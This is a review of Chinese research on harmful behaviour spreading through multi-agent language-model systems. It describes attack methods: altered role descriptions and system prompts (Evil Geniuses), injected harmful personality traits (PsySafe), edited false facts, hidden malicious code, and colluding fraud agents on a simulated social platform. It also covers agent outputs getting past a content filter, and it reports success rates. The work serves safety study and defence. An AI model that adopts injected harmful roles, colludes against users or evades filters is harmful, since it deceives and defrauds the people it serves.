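# Chinese studies of harmful behavior spreading through multi-agent language-model systems

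## Groups of language-model agents and the ways harm can pass between them

A language-model agent is a large language model that a developer has given a role, a memory and sometimes tools, so that it can act over several steps instead of answering a single question. Developers often connect several agents so that they can exchange messages. Since late 2023, research groups in China have run experiments on such groups to find out what happens when one or more agents turn harmful, and especially whether the harm spreads to the others. In the best known of these studies, *PsySafe*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added descriptions of harmful personalities to the text that agents read. Other teams have edited false facts into a model, rewritten the job descriptions in a simulated software company, and placed swindlers in a simulated social network.

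In a survey from Wuhan University, *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) consider defences against harmful prompts to a single model well established, but research on the risks of interaction among agents largely exploratory.

### What an agent consists of

Each agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on building weapons. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes the model produce content it was trained to refuse.

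The *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that defines an agent's role before a conversation starts. *Evil Geniuses* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2023) represents an agent as a model combined with its system prompt. Two agents with different names and jobs may therefore be the same model underneath, in which case text that jailbreaks one has a good chance of jailbreaking the other.

An agent's memory is a record of earlier messages that the software around the model keeps and adds to the next input. When the record grows too long, many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a store of documents for passages similar to the current query and adds only those. Tools are functions the agent can call, for example to run code or search the web. They increase the harm a jailbreak can do, because a jailbroken chatbot can write a malicious program, while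 a jailbroken agent with access to a computer can also run it.

### One round of messages between two agents

Tian and colleagues set out a round of conversation as a formula, and for two agents it is short. Let M(t) be the transcript at the start of round t, A₁ and A₂ the two agents, and I₁ and I₂ the messages they write:

- I₁(t) = A₁(M(t))
- I₂(t) = A₂(M(t), I₁(t))
- M(t+1) = M(t) together with I₁(t) and I₂(t)

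Suppose A₁ is a planner and A₂ is a programmer, and a user wants a script that tidies a folder of old files. The software sends the planner's model its system prompt and the user's request, and the planner writes a plan. The software then sends the programmer's model a different system prompt, the same request and the plan, and the programmer writes code. The software adds both the plan and the code to the transcript. In round two, the planner reads the code and comments on it.

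Suppose someone alters the planner's system prompt so that every plan includes a step that deletes the backups. The programmer is unaltered, but its model receives the harmful step as input from the planner, whose plans it is meant to carry out. It may refuse, or it may write the code. Xu and colleagues call the underlying weakness instruction boundary collapse, a failure to separate instructions the model should follow from content it should only process.

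The formula also shows that speaking order matters. Each agent reads the messages sent earlier in the same round, so a compromised first speaker reaches everyone in the chat within that round, while a compromised last speaker reaches nobody until the next one. An agent can read a harmful message without acting on it, so the experiments test whether the programmer does.

### Task teams and agent societies

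*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, counts a system as multi-agent only if it has at least two participants that others can address separately and whose outputs can affect one another. This excludes a single agent that plans, criticizes and checks its own work in successive steps. The definition is still wide and covers two quite different kinds of group.

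The Chinese studies usually reserve the term *multi-agent system* for a small team with assigned roles that exchanges messages to finish one task. Four software frameworks for building such teams come up again and again:

- CAMEL, as Zhang and colleagues configured it, has one agent that makes the task specific, one that plays the user and one that plays the assistant.
- AutoGen puts agents into a group chat. The same experimenters used two of them, a planner and an assistant, speaking in order.
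- MetaGPT copies the staff list of a software project: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality-assurance engineer.
- ChatDev simulates a whole software company. Tian and colleagues made it their main test bed because it has many agents and intricate relations between their roles.

An *agent society* is a large group of agents, each with its own goals, that interact on a shared platform. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) say in *When AI Agents Collude Online* that it differs from a task team in autonomy, scale and goals. Their simulation of financial fraud has 110 agents in its standard form and 1,100 in its largest. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 agents to simulate coordinated misinformation and e-commerce fraud. Both simulations run on OASIS, an open-source simulator of platforms such as Twitter and Reddit that supports up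 to a million simulated users.

At each step on OASIS, a recommendation system selects posts for each agent, the agent's model picks one of 23 actions (such as posting, commenting or following), and a server updates the platform for everyone. In the misinformation experiments, each of the thousand agents had a 2 percent chance of being active at any step, so about twenty acted at a time. The agents have no common task, and there is no point at which the group has finished.

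These differences affect how harm spreads and how it is measured. In a team, a later agent can hardly avoid a bad message, because its work builds on that message. On a platform, a bad post reaches only the agents the recommendation system shows it to, and they don't have to act on it. Studies of teams mostly measure the share of tasks that end in dangerous output, whereas studies of societies count victims, or likes and reposts. Percentages from the two kinds of study therefore can't be compared.

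### Routes from one agent to the next

Tests of *G-Safeguard* (2025), a defence for teams of agents, covered attacks that enter through an agent's prompt, tools or memory. These attacks corrupt a first agent, but the harm can spread to a second only if the two are connected.

Harm can pass between agents most directly through messages. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) describe how one model's output can contain an instruction or a bias that the next model accepts as valid input and passes on. They argue that moderating content at any single point then no longer isolates the fault. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, so it does not establish how often this happens.

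Harm spreads more slowly through a shared memory or document store than through direct messages, but it lasts longer. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) placed agents in a chatroom where every agent saw every message, and let some of them save the conversation for later retrieval. False claims from an altered agent entered the saved history and kept influencing agents that retrieved it after the conversation ended. Removing the compromised agent therefore does not repair the group if its messages are still in the store. Yang and colleagues list this route separately from direct messages for the same reason, and add that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread.

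On a social platform, harm often spreads through public posts. The recommendation system chooses who sees a post, partly by matching it to users' interests and partly by a popularity score, so other agents can widen its reach by liking it. A group of malicious accounts can do this more effectively than a single account. In the fraud simulation, Ren and colleagues added private messages to OASIS because real swindles tend to begin in public and end in a private chat. Benign agents can also use private messages to warn one another.

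### Three different things called "spread"

Researchers in this field use "spread" and "propagation" for events that have little in common except that they involve more than one agent.

In the simplest form of spread, an attacker compromises one agent, the others start with clean instructions, and after some conversation one or more of them repeat the falsehood or carry out the harmful act. Ju and colleagues tested this in a chatroom experiment. They altered the internal parameters of one agent, gave all the agents harmless prompts, and examined what the unaltered agents came to assert. To check that an effect like this comes from interaction, Yang and colleagues propose removing the relation between the agents and seeing whether the effect persists, shrinks or disappears. If it persists unchanged, the experiment has found a weakness of single agents, even though it appeared in a group.

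An attacker can also compromise several agents at once, without harm passing between them. The harmful text may sit in a user request that every agent reads, or in a description of the whole company that every agent receives with its role. All the agents then misbehave, and the transcript may look as if the harm had spread from one to another. Such an attack is still dangerous, and arguably easier to carry out, since agents in a team usually run on the same model and one text can defeat all of them. Tian and colleagues explain their results by a "domino effect", in which the jailbreak of one agent sets off others. But where the attack changes the description of the whole team, the transcript would look much the same if all the agents had been jailbroken at once. Zhang and colleagues count separately the tasks in which any agent behaves dangerously and the rounds in which all of them do. These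 counts measure how far the harm extends, but not how the agents became dangerous.

In the remaining case, agents whose instructions were malicious from the start work together to harm the other agents without converting them. Ren and colleagues, in the misinformation study, define collusion as two or more agents secretly coordinating in ways that depart from the rules the system's designer intended, to their own benefit and at others' expense. The coordination can be explicit, through messages or a leader, or tacit, through shared incentives and mutual adjustment. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, adds that colluding agents aim to get past safeguards built to inspect one agent at a time. It also contends that a colluding group's ability to defraud exceeds the sum of its members' individual abilities, because trust emerges from the group.

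In their fraud paper, Ren and colleagues describe malicious agents that "spontaneously collaborate". Each of these agents had a system prompt telling it to get as many benign agents as possible to transfer money, but could decide how to do so and whether to cooperate. The result is therefore about how well models work together on a fraud they have been assigned. It is not evidence that benign agents start committing fraud through contact with malicious ones.

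The categories can overlap within one experiment. When a benign agent on a simulated platform reposts a false story written by a malicious group, the group has coordinated and has also, in a weak sense, changed the benign agent. The following sections describe which of these events each study tested and whether its comparisons could distinguish that event from the others.

### The Chinese studies in order

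This report counts a study as Chinese if the paper lists its lead authors at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong, whatever their nationality. The rule gives a clear answer for most of the studies, but a less clear one for *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), which tested how well teams cope with members that make mistakes. The report includes it because its code is in the repository of CUHK-ARISE, a group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

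| Date | Study | Institutions | What the experimenters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Tian and colleagues, *Evil Geniuses* | Tsinghua University, Kuaishou, RealAI | Role descriptions of one agent or the whole team |
| January 2024 | Zhang and colleagues, *PsySafe* | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Dalian University of Technology, University of Science and Technology of China | Personality traits in the text that agents read |
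| July 2024 | Ju and colleagues, *Flooding Spread* | Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Baichuan | Facts held inside one agent's model |
| August 2024 | *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* | Chinese University of Hong Kong (from the code repository) | Errors inserted into agents' replies |
| July 2025 | Ren and colleagues, *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* | Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Shanghai AI Laboratory | A malicious minority on a simulated platform |
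| November 2025 | Ren and colleagues, *When AI Agents Collude Online* | Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beihang University | A team of swindlers on a simulated platform |

Papers on defending whole groups of agents appeared between the two clusters. *G-Safeguard* came out in February 2025, and *AgentSafe*, which relies on controlling how a team manages its data, followed in March.

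Jing Shao of Shanghai AI Laboratory is a corresponding author of *PsySafe* and both platform studies, and Qibing Ren is the first author of both platform studies. Agreement among these three papers is therefore weaker support than agreement among unconnected groups would be. The subject of the research also changed over time, from corrupting members of a small team to watching a malicious group at work in a crowd.

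Chinese papers on the subject also cite *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). In its simulations of up to a million agents, a single manipulated image placed in one agent's memory spread through paired conversations until almost all the agents behaved harmfully. The researchers worked at Sea AI Lab, the National University of Singapore and Singapore Management University, so under the rule above the paper is related work, not a Chinese study.

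The early experiments used models that are long out of date. Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, *PsySafe* ran mainly on a GPT-3.5 version from June 2023, and the chatroom study used the open models Vicuna, LLaMA 3 and Gemma. The percentages reported in these studies apply to those models and are now of historical interest.

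## Harmful role descriptions for one agent or the whole team

*Evil Geniuses*, which Tian and colleagues revised in February 2024, is one of the earliest studies of agents with harmful job descriptions. The researchers rewrote the standing instructions of agents in three frameworks, sent the teams harmful requests and counted how often they complied. Zhang and colleagues added harmful personality traits, rather than harmful jobs, to the text that agents read.

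*Evil Geniuses* claims that a team of agents is easier to corrupt than a single model, and that there is a domino effect in which one corrupted member triggers harmful behavior in the others.

### How one message reaches every agent

The two-agent formula extends to a team of any size. Number the agents 1 to n in speaking order. In round t, agent i writes the message I_i(t), and M(t) is again the transcript at the start of the round:

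- I_i(t) = A_i(M(t), I₁(t), …, I_{i−1}(t))
- M(t+1) = M(t) together with I₁(t), …, I_n(t)

If agent k writes a harmful message in round t, every agent i that speaks after k receives it in the list I₁(t), …, I_{i−1}(t). The earlier speakers read it in the next round, as part of M(t+1). In a team of seven, a harmful message from the fourth speaker reaches three agents in that round and the other three in the next. The formula never deletes messages, so the harmful one stays in every agent's input until the conversation ends.

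The formula covers only what each agent reads, but a domino effect also requires the unaltered agents to act on it. The formula also only approximates ChatDev, the system Tian and colleagues used for most of their tests. *Communicative Agents for Software Development* (Qian, Cong and colleagues, 2023) describes ChatDev as a chain of two-agent chats. In the design phase, the chief executive (CEO) and chief product officer (CPO) decide what kind of software to build, and then the CEO and chief technology officer (CTO) choose a programming language. The programmer works separately with the CTO and an art designer in the coding phase, and with a reviewer and a tester in the testing phase. Each chat keeps its own record, and later chats build on the decisions and code from earlier ones. The programmer may therefore never see the CPO's exact words, only a design based on them.

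### Two places to put a harmful role

Tian and colleagues altered either the description of the whole team, which they call a system-level attack, or the role descriptions of individual agents, which they call an agent-level attack. A system-level attack changes every A_i in the formula before any agent has spoken, so all the agents start out corrupted. Only changing a single role can test the domino effect, because it alters only A_k, and any misbehavior by the other agents must then come from the messages they read or from their own weaknesses.

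*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,356 test cases for attacks on agent teams, distinguishes altered role descriptions from altered inputs (the user's instructions, an agent's memory or its tool descriptions) and from messages changed in transit. An agent with an altered role keeps writing new harmful messages adapted to the conversation. The later faulty-agent experiments mainly altered messages instead.

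### What the researchers counted

The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a standard collection for testing whether models refuse. Tian and colleagues found many near-duplicates in it, so they also built a smaller set by sorting the questions into ten categories, removing repeats and adding new questions. Two further categories, attacks on other AI models and AI rebellion, brought the total to 72 questions. Each question therefore accounts for about 1.4 percentage points, so small differences in the results below amount to one or two questions.

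They used three attack success rates:

- *No refusal* counts any reply that doesn't explicitly reject the request.
- *Partly harmful* counts replies that contain some of the harmful behavior.
- *Fully harmful* counts replies that set out the harmful behavior in full.

The no-refusal rate is by far the loosest measure, since it counts evasive or useless answers as successes. It may be especially inflated for a simulated software company, whose agents are instructed to produce something whatever the request. The fully harmful rate is the better measure of danger.

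Before using the altered descriptions on a team, the researchers tested them on single language models. The team-level text initially produced a no-refusal rate of 45.96 percent and the agent-level text 39.62 percent. After further rounds of refinement, these rates rose to 88.65 and 97.50 percent. Because no agents were talking to each other in this test, the rates measure only how well each text works as a jailbreak.

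### Results by number of agents

Tian and colleagues compared teams of different sizes by putting a fixed jailbreak template into the system roles of each framework. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 except in the last row.

| System | Agents | 72 questions: fully harmful (%) | 72 questions: partly harmful (%) | 72 questions: no refusal (%) | AdvBench: no refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 15.28 | 41.67 | 88.89 | 95.19 |
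| GPT-4 alone | 1 | 20.83 | 30.55 | 61.11 | 56.15 |
| CAMEL | 2 | 29.17 | 34.72 | 94.44 | 96.92 |
| MetaGPT | 5 | 31.94 | 47.22 | 98.61 | 97.31 |
| ChatDev | 7 | 40.28 | 51.38 | 98.61 | 100.00 |
| ChatDev on GPT-4 | 7 | 38.89 | 43.06 | 87.50 | 81.92 |

The fully harmful rate rises with each increase in team size, from 11 of 72 questions for GPT-3.5 alone to 29 for ChatDev. Tian and colleagues offer three explanations: agents in different roles differ in how easily they can be jailbroken, multiple conversations give the attack more chances to succeed, and one jailbroken agent can lead others to become jailbroken. The first two don't involve harmful behavior spreading between agents.

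Larger teams could succeed more often simply because they have more agents that might produce harmful output. If each agent independently had GPT-3.5's 15.28 percent chance of producing fully harmful output, and one such output were enough for success, a team of n agents would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 0.1528)ⁿ. That is 28 percent for two agents, 56 percent for five and 69 percent for seven. CAMEL's 29.17 percent is almost the same as the two-agent figure, and the rates for the two larger teams are well below the figures calculated for their sizes. Agents that share a model aren't independent, so the calculation can't establish the mechanism, but it does mean that the rise with team size is not evidence for a domino effect.

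The comparison has other problems. The three frameworks differ in their instructions, workflow and type of output as well as in their number of agents. Attacks also had 10 steps to succeed against a team but only 5 against a single agent.

The GPT-4 results suggest another explanation, the form of the output. Tian and colleagues attribute most of GPT-4's discarded responses to a content filter, and found that ChatDev could get past it because its agents deliver programs and documents. This would help explain why the fully harmful rate nearly doubles from GPT-4 alone to ChatDev on GPT-4. The ability to get past the filter is a real danger of agent teams, but the filter would also miss the same program if a single agent had written it.

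### Results by point of entry and role

For the remaining tests, the researchers ran the agents on GPT-3.5 and used harmful descriptions written to fit ChatDev's roles and phases. The percentages refer to the 72 questions.

| Description altered | No refusal (%) | Partly harmful (%) | Fully harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole team (team-level) | 97.22 | 54.17 | 43.06 |
| Design phase only | 90.28 | 48.61 | 34.72 |
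| Coding phase only | 73.61 | 37.50 | 23.61 |
| Testing phase only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Documenting phase only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Agent roles (agent-level) | 93.06 | 36.11 | 27.78 |
| CPO only | 80.56 | 34.72 | 20.83 |
| CEO only | 75.00 | 29.17 | 16.67 |
| CTO only | 68.06 | 26.39 | 18.06 |
| Programmer only | 6.94 | 4.17 | 1.39 |
| Reviewer only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Altering the whole team's description worked better than altering agent roles, by 3 questions on the no-refusal measure and 11 on the fully harmful measure. The agent-level result is higher than the rate for any single role, so it presumably reflects changes to several agents at once.

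The gap between senior and junior roles is much larger. Tian and colleagues conclude that an agent's influence is directly proportional to its rank, because senior agents give the orders. The results for the three executives don't fit this conclusion. The CPO had a higher success rate than the CEO on all three measures, and the CEO had the lowest fully harmful rate of the three, although only three questions separate them. The effect of rank is also hard to separate from that of speaking order, because all three executives take part in the design phase and the programmer and reviewer join later. Tian and colleagues offer order as an explanation for the results by phase, because an attack at the start can affect everything after it, while a late attack may come after earlier agents have stopped the job.

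A later study, *Shadows in the Code* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from Renmin University of China and Ant Group, found nearly the opposite pattern. The researchers altered the agents of one or more phases in ChatDev, MetaGPT and a third framework, AgentVerse, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The user asked for something harmless, such as a body-mass calculator, and the altered agents were to hide malicious functions in it. Compromised coding or testing agents were significantly more dangerous than compromised design agents. With the most effective choice of agents, the attack succeeded in 71 percent of cases in ChatDev, 84 percent in MetaGPT and 45 percent in AgentVerse. GPT-4o judged the outcomes and agreed with human raters about 86 percent of the time.

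The difference probably comes from the request. Tian and colleagues gave the team a request that any agent might refuse, so an attacker needed to control the agents that received it first. No agent has a reason to refuse an innocent request, so the attacker instead needs to control the agents that handle the finished code. The finding that senior agents matter most therefore holds for openly harmful requests, and a developer who protected only those agents would leave the team open to attacks through the agents that handle the code.

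Wang and colleagues also tried putting protective rules into the agents' own descriptions, a defence that Tian and colleagues had only suggested. When the user was malicious and the agents honest, this reduced attack success by a reported 73% in ChatDev, 40% in MetaGPT and 49% in AgentVerse. Against compromised agents, the rules had to go into the user's request instead, and the reductions were 45%, 7% and 42% respectively. The defence therefore did little for MetaGPT, which was the most exposed of the three to compromised agents.

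### Does the domino effect appear in the data?

Demonstrating a domino effect would require altering one agent, recording what the unaltered agents do, and comparing the results with those of the same team with no agent altered. Tian and colleagues altered single roles in ChatDev, but their tables give only one success rate for each experiment. The tables include no separate figures for the agents whose roles were intact and no results for an unaltered team.

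The reviewer's row can partly stand in for the missing comparison. With only the reviewer altered, the team refused all 72 requests, so the other agents did not comply on their own. With only the CPO altered, 58 of the 72 were not refused. Altering one role clearly changed the result of the conversation, but the CPO's own replies may account for the whole change, since a single reply without a refusal could count as a success.

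The phase results are more suggestive of a domino effect. When the researchers altered only the testing phase, the intact design and coding agents refused every request. When they altered only the coding phase, 53 requests went unrefused, so the intact design agents evidently let at least those through. If the phases ran in their usual order and the model behaved consistently from run to run, the intact coding agents must have refused those 53 requests in the testing experiment. But when the researchers altered only the design phase, 65 requests went unrefused and 25 ended in fully harmful output. If the scores describe the finished software, coding agents that would otherwise have refused went along with a corrupted design, which is what a domino effect would look like. If the scores count any reply in the conversation, the altered design agents could have produced all of these results themselves.

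Tian and colleagues illustrate the domino effect directly with only one worked example, from the design phase. In it, they observe agents gradually adopting one another's harmful values and breaking a harmful task into smaller steps that look less toxic, which other agents then carry out. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. In the rest of the results, the domino effect is inferred from higher overall success.

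Later researchers have introduced harm at one point in a system and followed its spread. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses two examples of this work. *Agent Smith* used a manipulated image, and *Prompt Infection* studied text that copies itself between communicating agents.

An experiment in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) comes closest to the missing test. An attacker tried to mislead a worker agent, which then reported its conclusion to an aggregator, an agent that combines the work of others. The aggregator saw neither the attack nor the original source. The experimenters tested five models as aggregators, with 150 to 180 items each. The aggregators made no errors in 780 cases after an honest worker's report, but were wrong 94.7 to 98.0 percent of the time after an attacked worker's report. When the attack had fooled the worker, the aggregator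 repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases.

That is a clear measurement of harm passing from one agent to the next, with the honest control that *Evil Geniuses* lacks. However, the harm consisted of false conclusions, and the aggregator had no source to check them against. Under those conditions, a model can repeat another agent's mistake much more easily than it can write something it was trained to refuse, which is what the programmer in ChatDev would have had to do.

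## PsySafe: giving agents harmful personality traits

*PsySafe* came out two months after *Evil Geniuses*. Zhang and colleagues use a method called *trait injection*, in which an agent keeps its assigned job, such as programming, but the text it reads also describes it as someone who deceives, betrays and harms others. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

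Trait injection can make agents answer harmful requests, as an ordinary jailbreak does, and can also make them respond to a harmless request with something harmful. In one published transcript, the user asks for a web application that displays air-quality data, and the attacked agents plan one that misleads its users about pollution. If the traits are in the system prompt, a filter on the user's requests will not detect the attack, because the request itself is harmless.

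### The traits and where they enter

Zhang and colleagues take the traits from a scheme in moral psychology that sorts moral principles into six dimensions: care for others, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority, purity and liberty. The injected description gives the agent the negative side of all six. The researchers also add an "inducement instruction" that tells the agent to keep to the injected personality and, for dangerous tasks only, text that hides the intention behind the request.

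They tried three arrangements:

- In an *input attack*, the text goes into the user's request. It is then part of the transcript M(1) and reaches every agent that reads the request.
- In a *system-prompt attack*, the text goes into the agents' standing instructions, beside their normal job descriptions. This changes the agent A_i itself.
- In a *combined attack*, the text goes into both.

A high-frequency version repeats the attack text after every agent's turn.

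### Frameworks and tasks

Zhang and colleagues attacked CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and AutoGPT. AutoGPT is a program that pursues a goal by planning and acting over many steps. They took two agents from its pipeline, a goals agent that defines a role and sets its goals, and a thought agent that reasons about those goals, plans, criticizes the plan and chooses an action. By the definition Yang and colleagues use, AutoGPT is a borderline case of a team, because its two agents are successive steps of one program.

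CAMEL and AutoGen ran for three rounds of conversation, and MetaGPT and AutoGPT ran for one. In MetaGPT, the researchers judged only the documents that the product manager, architect and project manager agents wrote.

The full set has 859 tasks, of which 659 are dangerous and 200 are harmless. Half of the harmless tasks are general instructions and half are programming jobs. Most of the published rates for harmless tasks are fractions of 196 rather than 200, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a total of 855 on the dataset's web page, so four harmless tasks were probably dropped before the experiments.

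The dangerous tasks fall into 13 categories that vary widely in seriousness. The three largest are malware (91 tasks), illegal activity (83) and physical harm (77). But 156 tasks, almost a quarter, concern government decisions, financial advice, health consultation, political lobbying or legal opinions. An answer to one of these may break a company's usage policy without hurting anyone.

Zhang and colleagues ran their ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time, on a subset of 125 tasks to reduce the cost of using commercial models. The subset has 60 harmless tasks and 65 dangerous ones (five from each category), so one task changes a rate by about 1.6 percentage points. All the ablations used AutoGen.

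### Process danger and joint danger

A judge rates each agent's contribution in each round as dangerous (1) or safe (0). Let f(p, r, i) be the rating of agent i in round r of task p, and let P be the number of tasks. The two rates are:

- process danger rate = (number of tasks with f(p, r, i) = 1 for at least one agent in at least one round) / P
- joint danger rate in round r = (number of tasks with f(p, r, i) = 1 for every agent i) / P

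The formula in the paper's appendix computes process danger separately for each round, but the published results give one figure for the whole conversation.

Suppose the planner in AutoGen writes a harmful plan in round one, the assistant refuses to carry it out, and both behave well from then on. The task counts towards process danger but not towards joint danger in any round. If instead the planner behaves badly only in round one and the assistant, following the plan, only in round two, harm has passed from one agent to the other, but joint danger is still zero in both rounds. Joint danger can therefore be zero when contagion has occurred, and it can be above zero without contagion if an attacker altered both agents beforehand.

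Process danger has a different weakness. It can't fall once any agent has misbehaved, so a team that recovers immediately can still have a rate of 100 percent.

The judge was GPT-3.5, the same model that ran the agents in most of the experiments. To check its ratings, one person with a bachelor's degree rated whether conversations produced by the combined attack posed a risk to society or humanity. The human's danger rates were close to the model's but slightly higher, because GPT-3.5 had rated some hazardous content safe. The published rates may therefore be a little low. With only one rater, the researchers couldn't measure how much human raters would agree.

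The check also covered only attacked teams, so it provides little evidence about false alarms. But on harmless tasks, the judge found danger in 0 to 5.6 percent of the unattacked teams' conversations, so its false-alarm rate on such tasks was at most roughly 5.6 percent.

### A personality test for agents

Zhang and colleagues also gave each agent a personality test adapted from the Dirty Dozen, a 12-item questionnaire on the Dark Triad of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. For each item, the agent writes out its reasoning and then chooses "not me" (1 point), "describes me somewhat" (5 points) or "definitely me" (9 points), so totals range from 12 to 108. Unattacked teams averaged between 26 and 37, which is what an agent would score by choosing the middle answer for about four to six items and the lowest for the rest.

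A team's score is the mean of its agents' average scores. PsySafe also reports the standard deviation between agents, which is the most useful number in the study for identifying the altered agents.

The test is not fully independent of the attack, because the injected text describes the agent as deceitful and indifferent to others, and a Dark Triad questionnaire covers much the same traits. A high score partly confirms that the model is answering in the character it was given.

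### Results in the four frameworks

The table gives the percentage of tasks with process danger, and with joint danger in the first and last rounds.

| Framework and attack | Harmless: process | Harmless: joint, round 1 | Harmless: joint, round 3 | Dangerous: process | Dangerous: joint, round 1 | Dangerous: joint, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL, none | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
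| CAMEL, input | 94.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 85.2 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| CAMEL, combined | 98.0 | 40.3 | 28.1 | 96.8 | 32.3 | 24.4 |
| AutoGen, none | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| AutoGen, input | 99.5 | 30.6 | 19.9 | 76.9 | 25.5 | 4.2 |
| AutoGen, combined | 100.0 | 51.0 | 41.3 | 97.7 | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| MetaGPT, none | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 14.7 | 2.3 | – |
| MetaGPT, input | 2.6 | 0.0 | – | 51.7 | 16.3 | – |
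| MetaGPT, combined | 57.0 | 2.1 | – | 80.8 | 33.4 | – |
| AutoGPT, none | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 3.6 | 0.2 | – |
| AutoGPT, input | 94.4 | 60.2 | – | 97.0 | 74.1 | – |
| AutoGPT, combined | 94.9 | 66.8 | – | 95.3 | 73.6 | – |

Unlike *Evil Geniuses*, *PsySafe* includes unattacked teams, which makes the effect of the attack clear. In AutoGen, the combined attack raised process danger on harmless tasks from 2.0 to 100 percent, meaning that at least one agent did something dangerous in every conversation. Both agents did so in 51.0 percent of tasks in round one and 41.3 percent in round three.

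The same attack on AutoGen produced much less joint danger on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones, at 13.6 percent in round one and 7.5 percent in round three. Zhang and colleagues explain that every AutoGen agent reads the user's dangerous request, which triggers the refusals that developers trained into the model. A harmless request, such as one for a web application, does not trigger them. On dangerous tasks, the input attack alone produced more joint danger in round one (25.5 percent) than the combined attack, although the combined attack had the higher process danger.

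The differences between frameworks are harder to interpret, partly because joint danger is less likely with more agents. If each agent misbehaved independently with probability q, the joint danger rate would be q² for AutoGen's two agents and q³ for CAMEL's three. The round-one rates on harmless tasks, 51.0 percent for AutoGen and 40.3 percent for CAMEL, would then imply a q of about 0.71 and 0.74 respectively, so CAMEL's individual agents would be no safer than AutoGen's.

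MetaGPT was the least dangerous framework on harmless tasks. The researchers credit its agents' fixed cycle of reasoning and acting, but they did not test MetaGPT without it. They also judged only MetaGPT's planning documents, which may leave less room for dangerous content than conversations do.

### Which agents received the traits

Zhang and colleagues do not state whose system prompts they altered. The answer decides whether joint danger says anything about harm passing between agents, and the test scores supply most of it. These are the scores on harmless tasks, with the standard deviation between agents:

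| Framework | No attack | Input attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | 29.99 ± 3.47 | 41.10 ± 22.65 | 76.61 ± 1.31 |
| AutoGen | 32.95 ± 0.89 | 51.08 ± 5.07 | 81.90 ± 9.46 |
| MetaGPT | 33.64 ± 6.62 | 60.10 ± 19.10 | 79.91 ± 8.13 |
| AutoGPT | 29.30 ± 4.80 | 58.51 ± 24.79 | 88.10 ± 1.78 |

In CAMEL, only the task specifier reads the user's request, and the AI user and AI assistant work from the specifier's version. Under the input attack, the three agents averaged 41.1 with a very wide spread. One agent at about 70 and two in the twenties would produce these figures, which fits the researchers' remark that an input attack mainly contaminates the "first" agent.

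Under the combined attack, all three agents score within two points of the mean of 76.6, with a standard deviation of 1.31. The AI user and AI assistant had gone from the twenties to around 77. The attacked request doesn't reach them, and the specifier's message had hardly changed their scores under the input attack, so the increase must have come from their own system prompts. The researchers evidently altered every agent's system prompt in CAMEL. The same reasoning applies to AutoGPT, where the standard deviation fell from 24.79 to 1.78.

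Under the combined attack, both AutoGen agents misbehave in 51.0 percent of harmless tasks, but both already have the harmful traits in their instructions. The headline figures therefore measure how reliably a description of a harmful personality corrupts a model and how often two corrupted agents misbehave at the same time, not whether harmful behavior spreads between agents.

The input attack is closer to a test of spread, at least in frameworks where some agents never see the user's request. That excludes AutoGen, where both agents read it. In CAMEL, at least one agent was dangerous in 94.9 percent of harmless tasks, but all three were dangerous together in round one in only 2.0 percent, or about 4 of 196 tasks. Harm that entered through the specifier rarely spread to the whole team. The rate for all three agents would miss cases in which the specifier corrupted only one of the others,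 and the researchers don't publish separate rates for each agent.

AutoGPT gave nearly the opposite result. Under the input attack, one of its agents must have scored roughly 76 to 83 on the personality test and the other 34 to 41, not far above the 29.3 of an unattacked team. Yet both agents behaved dangerously in 60.2 percent of harmless tasks, compared with none without an attack. This is the best sign in *PsySafe* of harm passing from one agent to another, because the second agent behaved dangerously even though its test answers had barely changed.

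The difference from CAMEL may come from what one agent passes to the other. AutoGPT's goals agent writes the role and goals that the thought agent pursues, so a corrupted goals agent in effect writes the thought agent's instructions. CAMEL's specifier only rewords a task. The thought agent may also have received the attacked user request directly. That would explain the danger equally well, but the agent's test score should then have risen, as both agents' scores did in AutoGen.

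### What each part of the attack contributes

On the subset of 125 tasks, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the combined attack one by one. They also tried the top-rated jailbreak from a public collection.

| Attack on AutoGen | Test score, harmless | Harmless: process (%) | Harmless: joint, round 1 (%) | Dangerous: process (%) | Dangerous: joint, round 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full combined attack | 85.04 | 100.0 | 38.0 | 98.4 | 38.4 |
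| Without the traits | 33.63 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 10.8 |
| Without the inducement instruction | 58.82 | 85.0 | 1.6 | 92.3 | 6.2 |
| Without hiding the intention | – | – | – | 92.3 | 16.9 |
| Public jailbreak | 34.72 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 6.1 |

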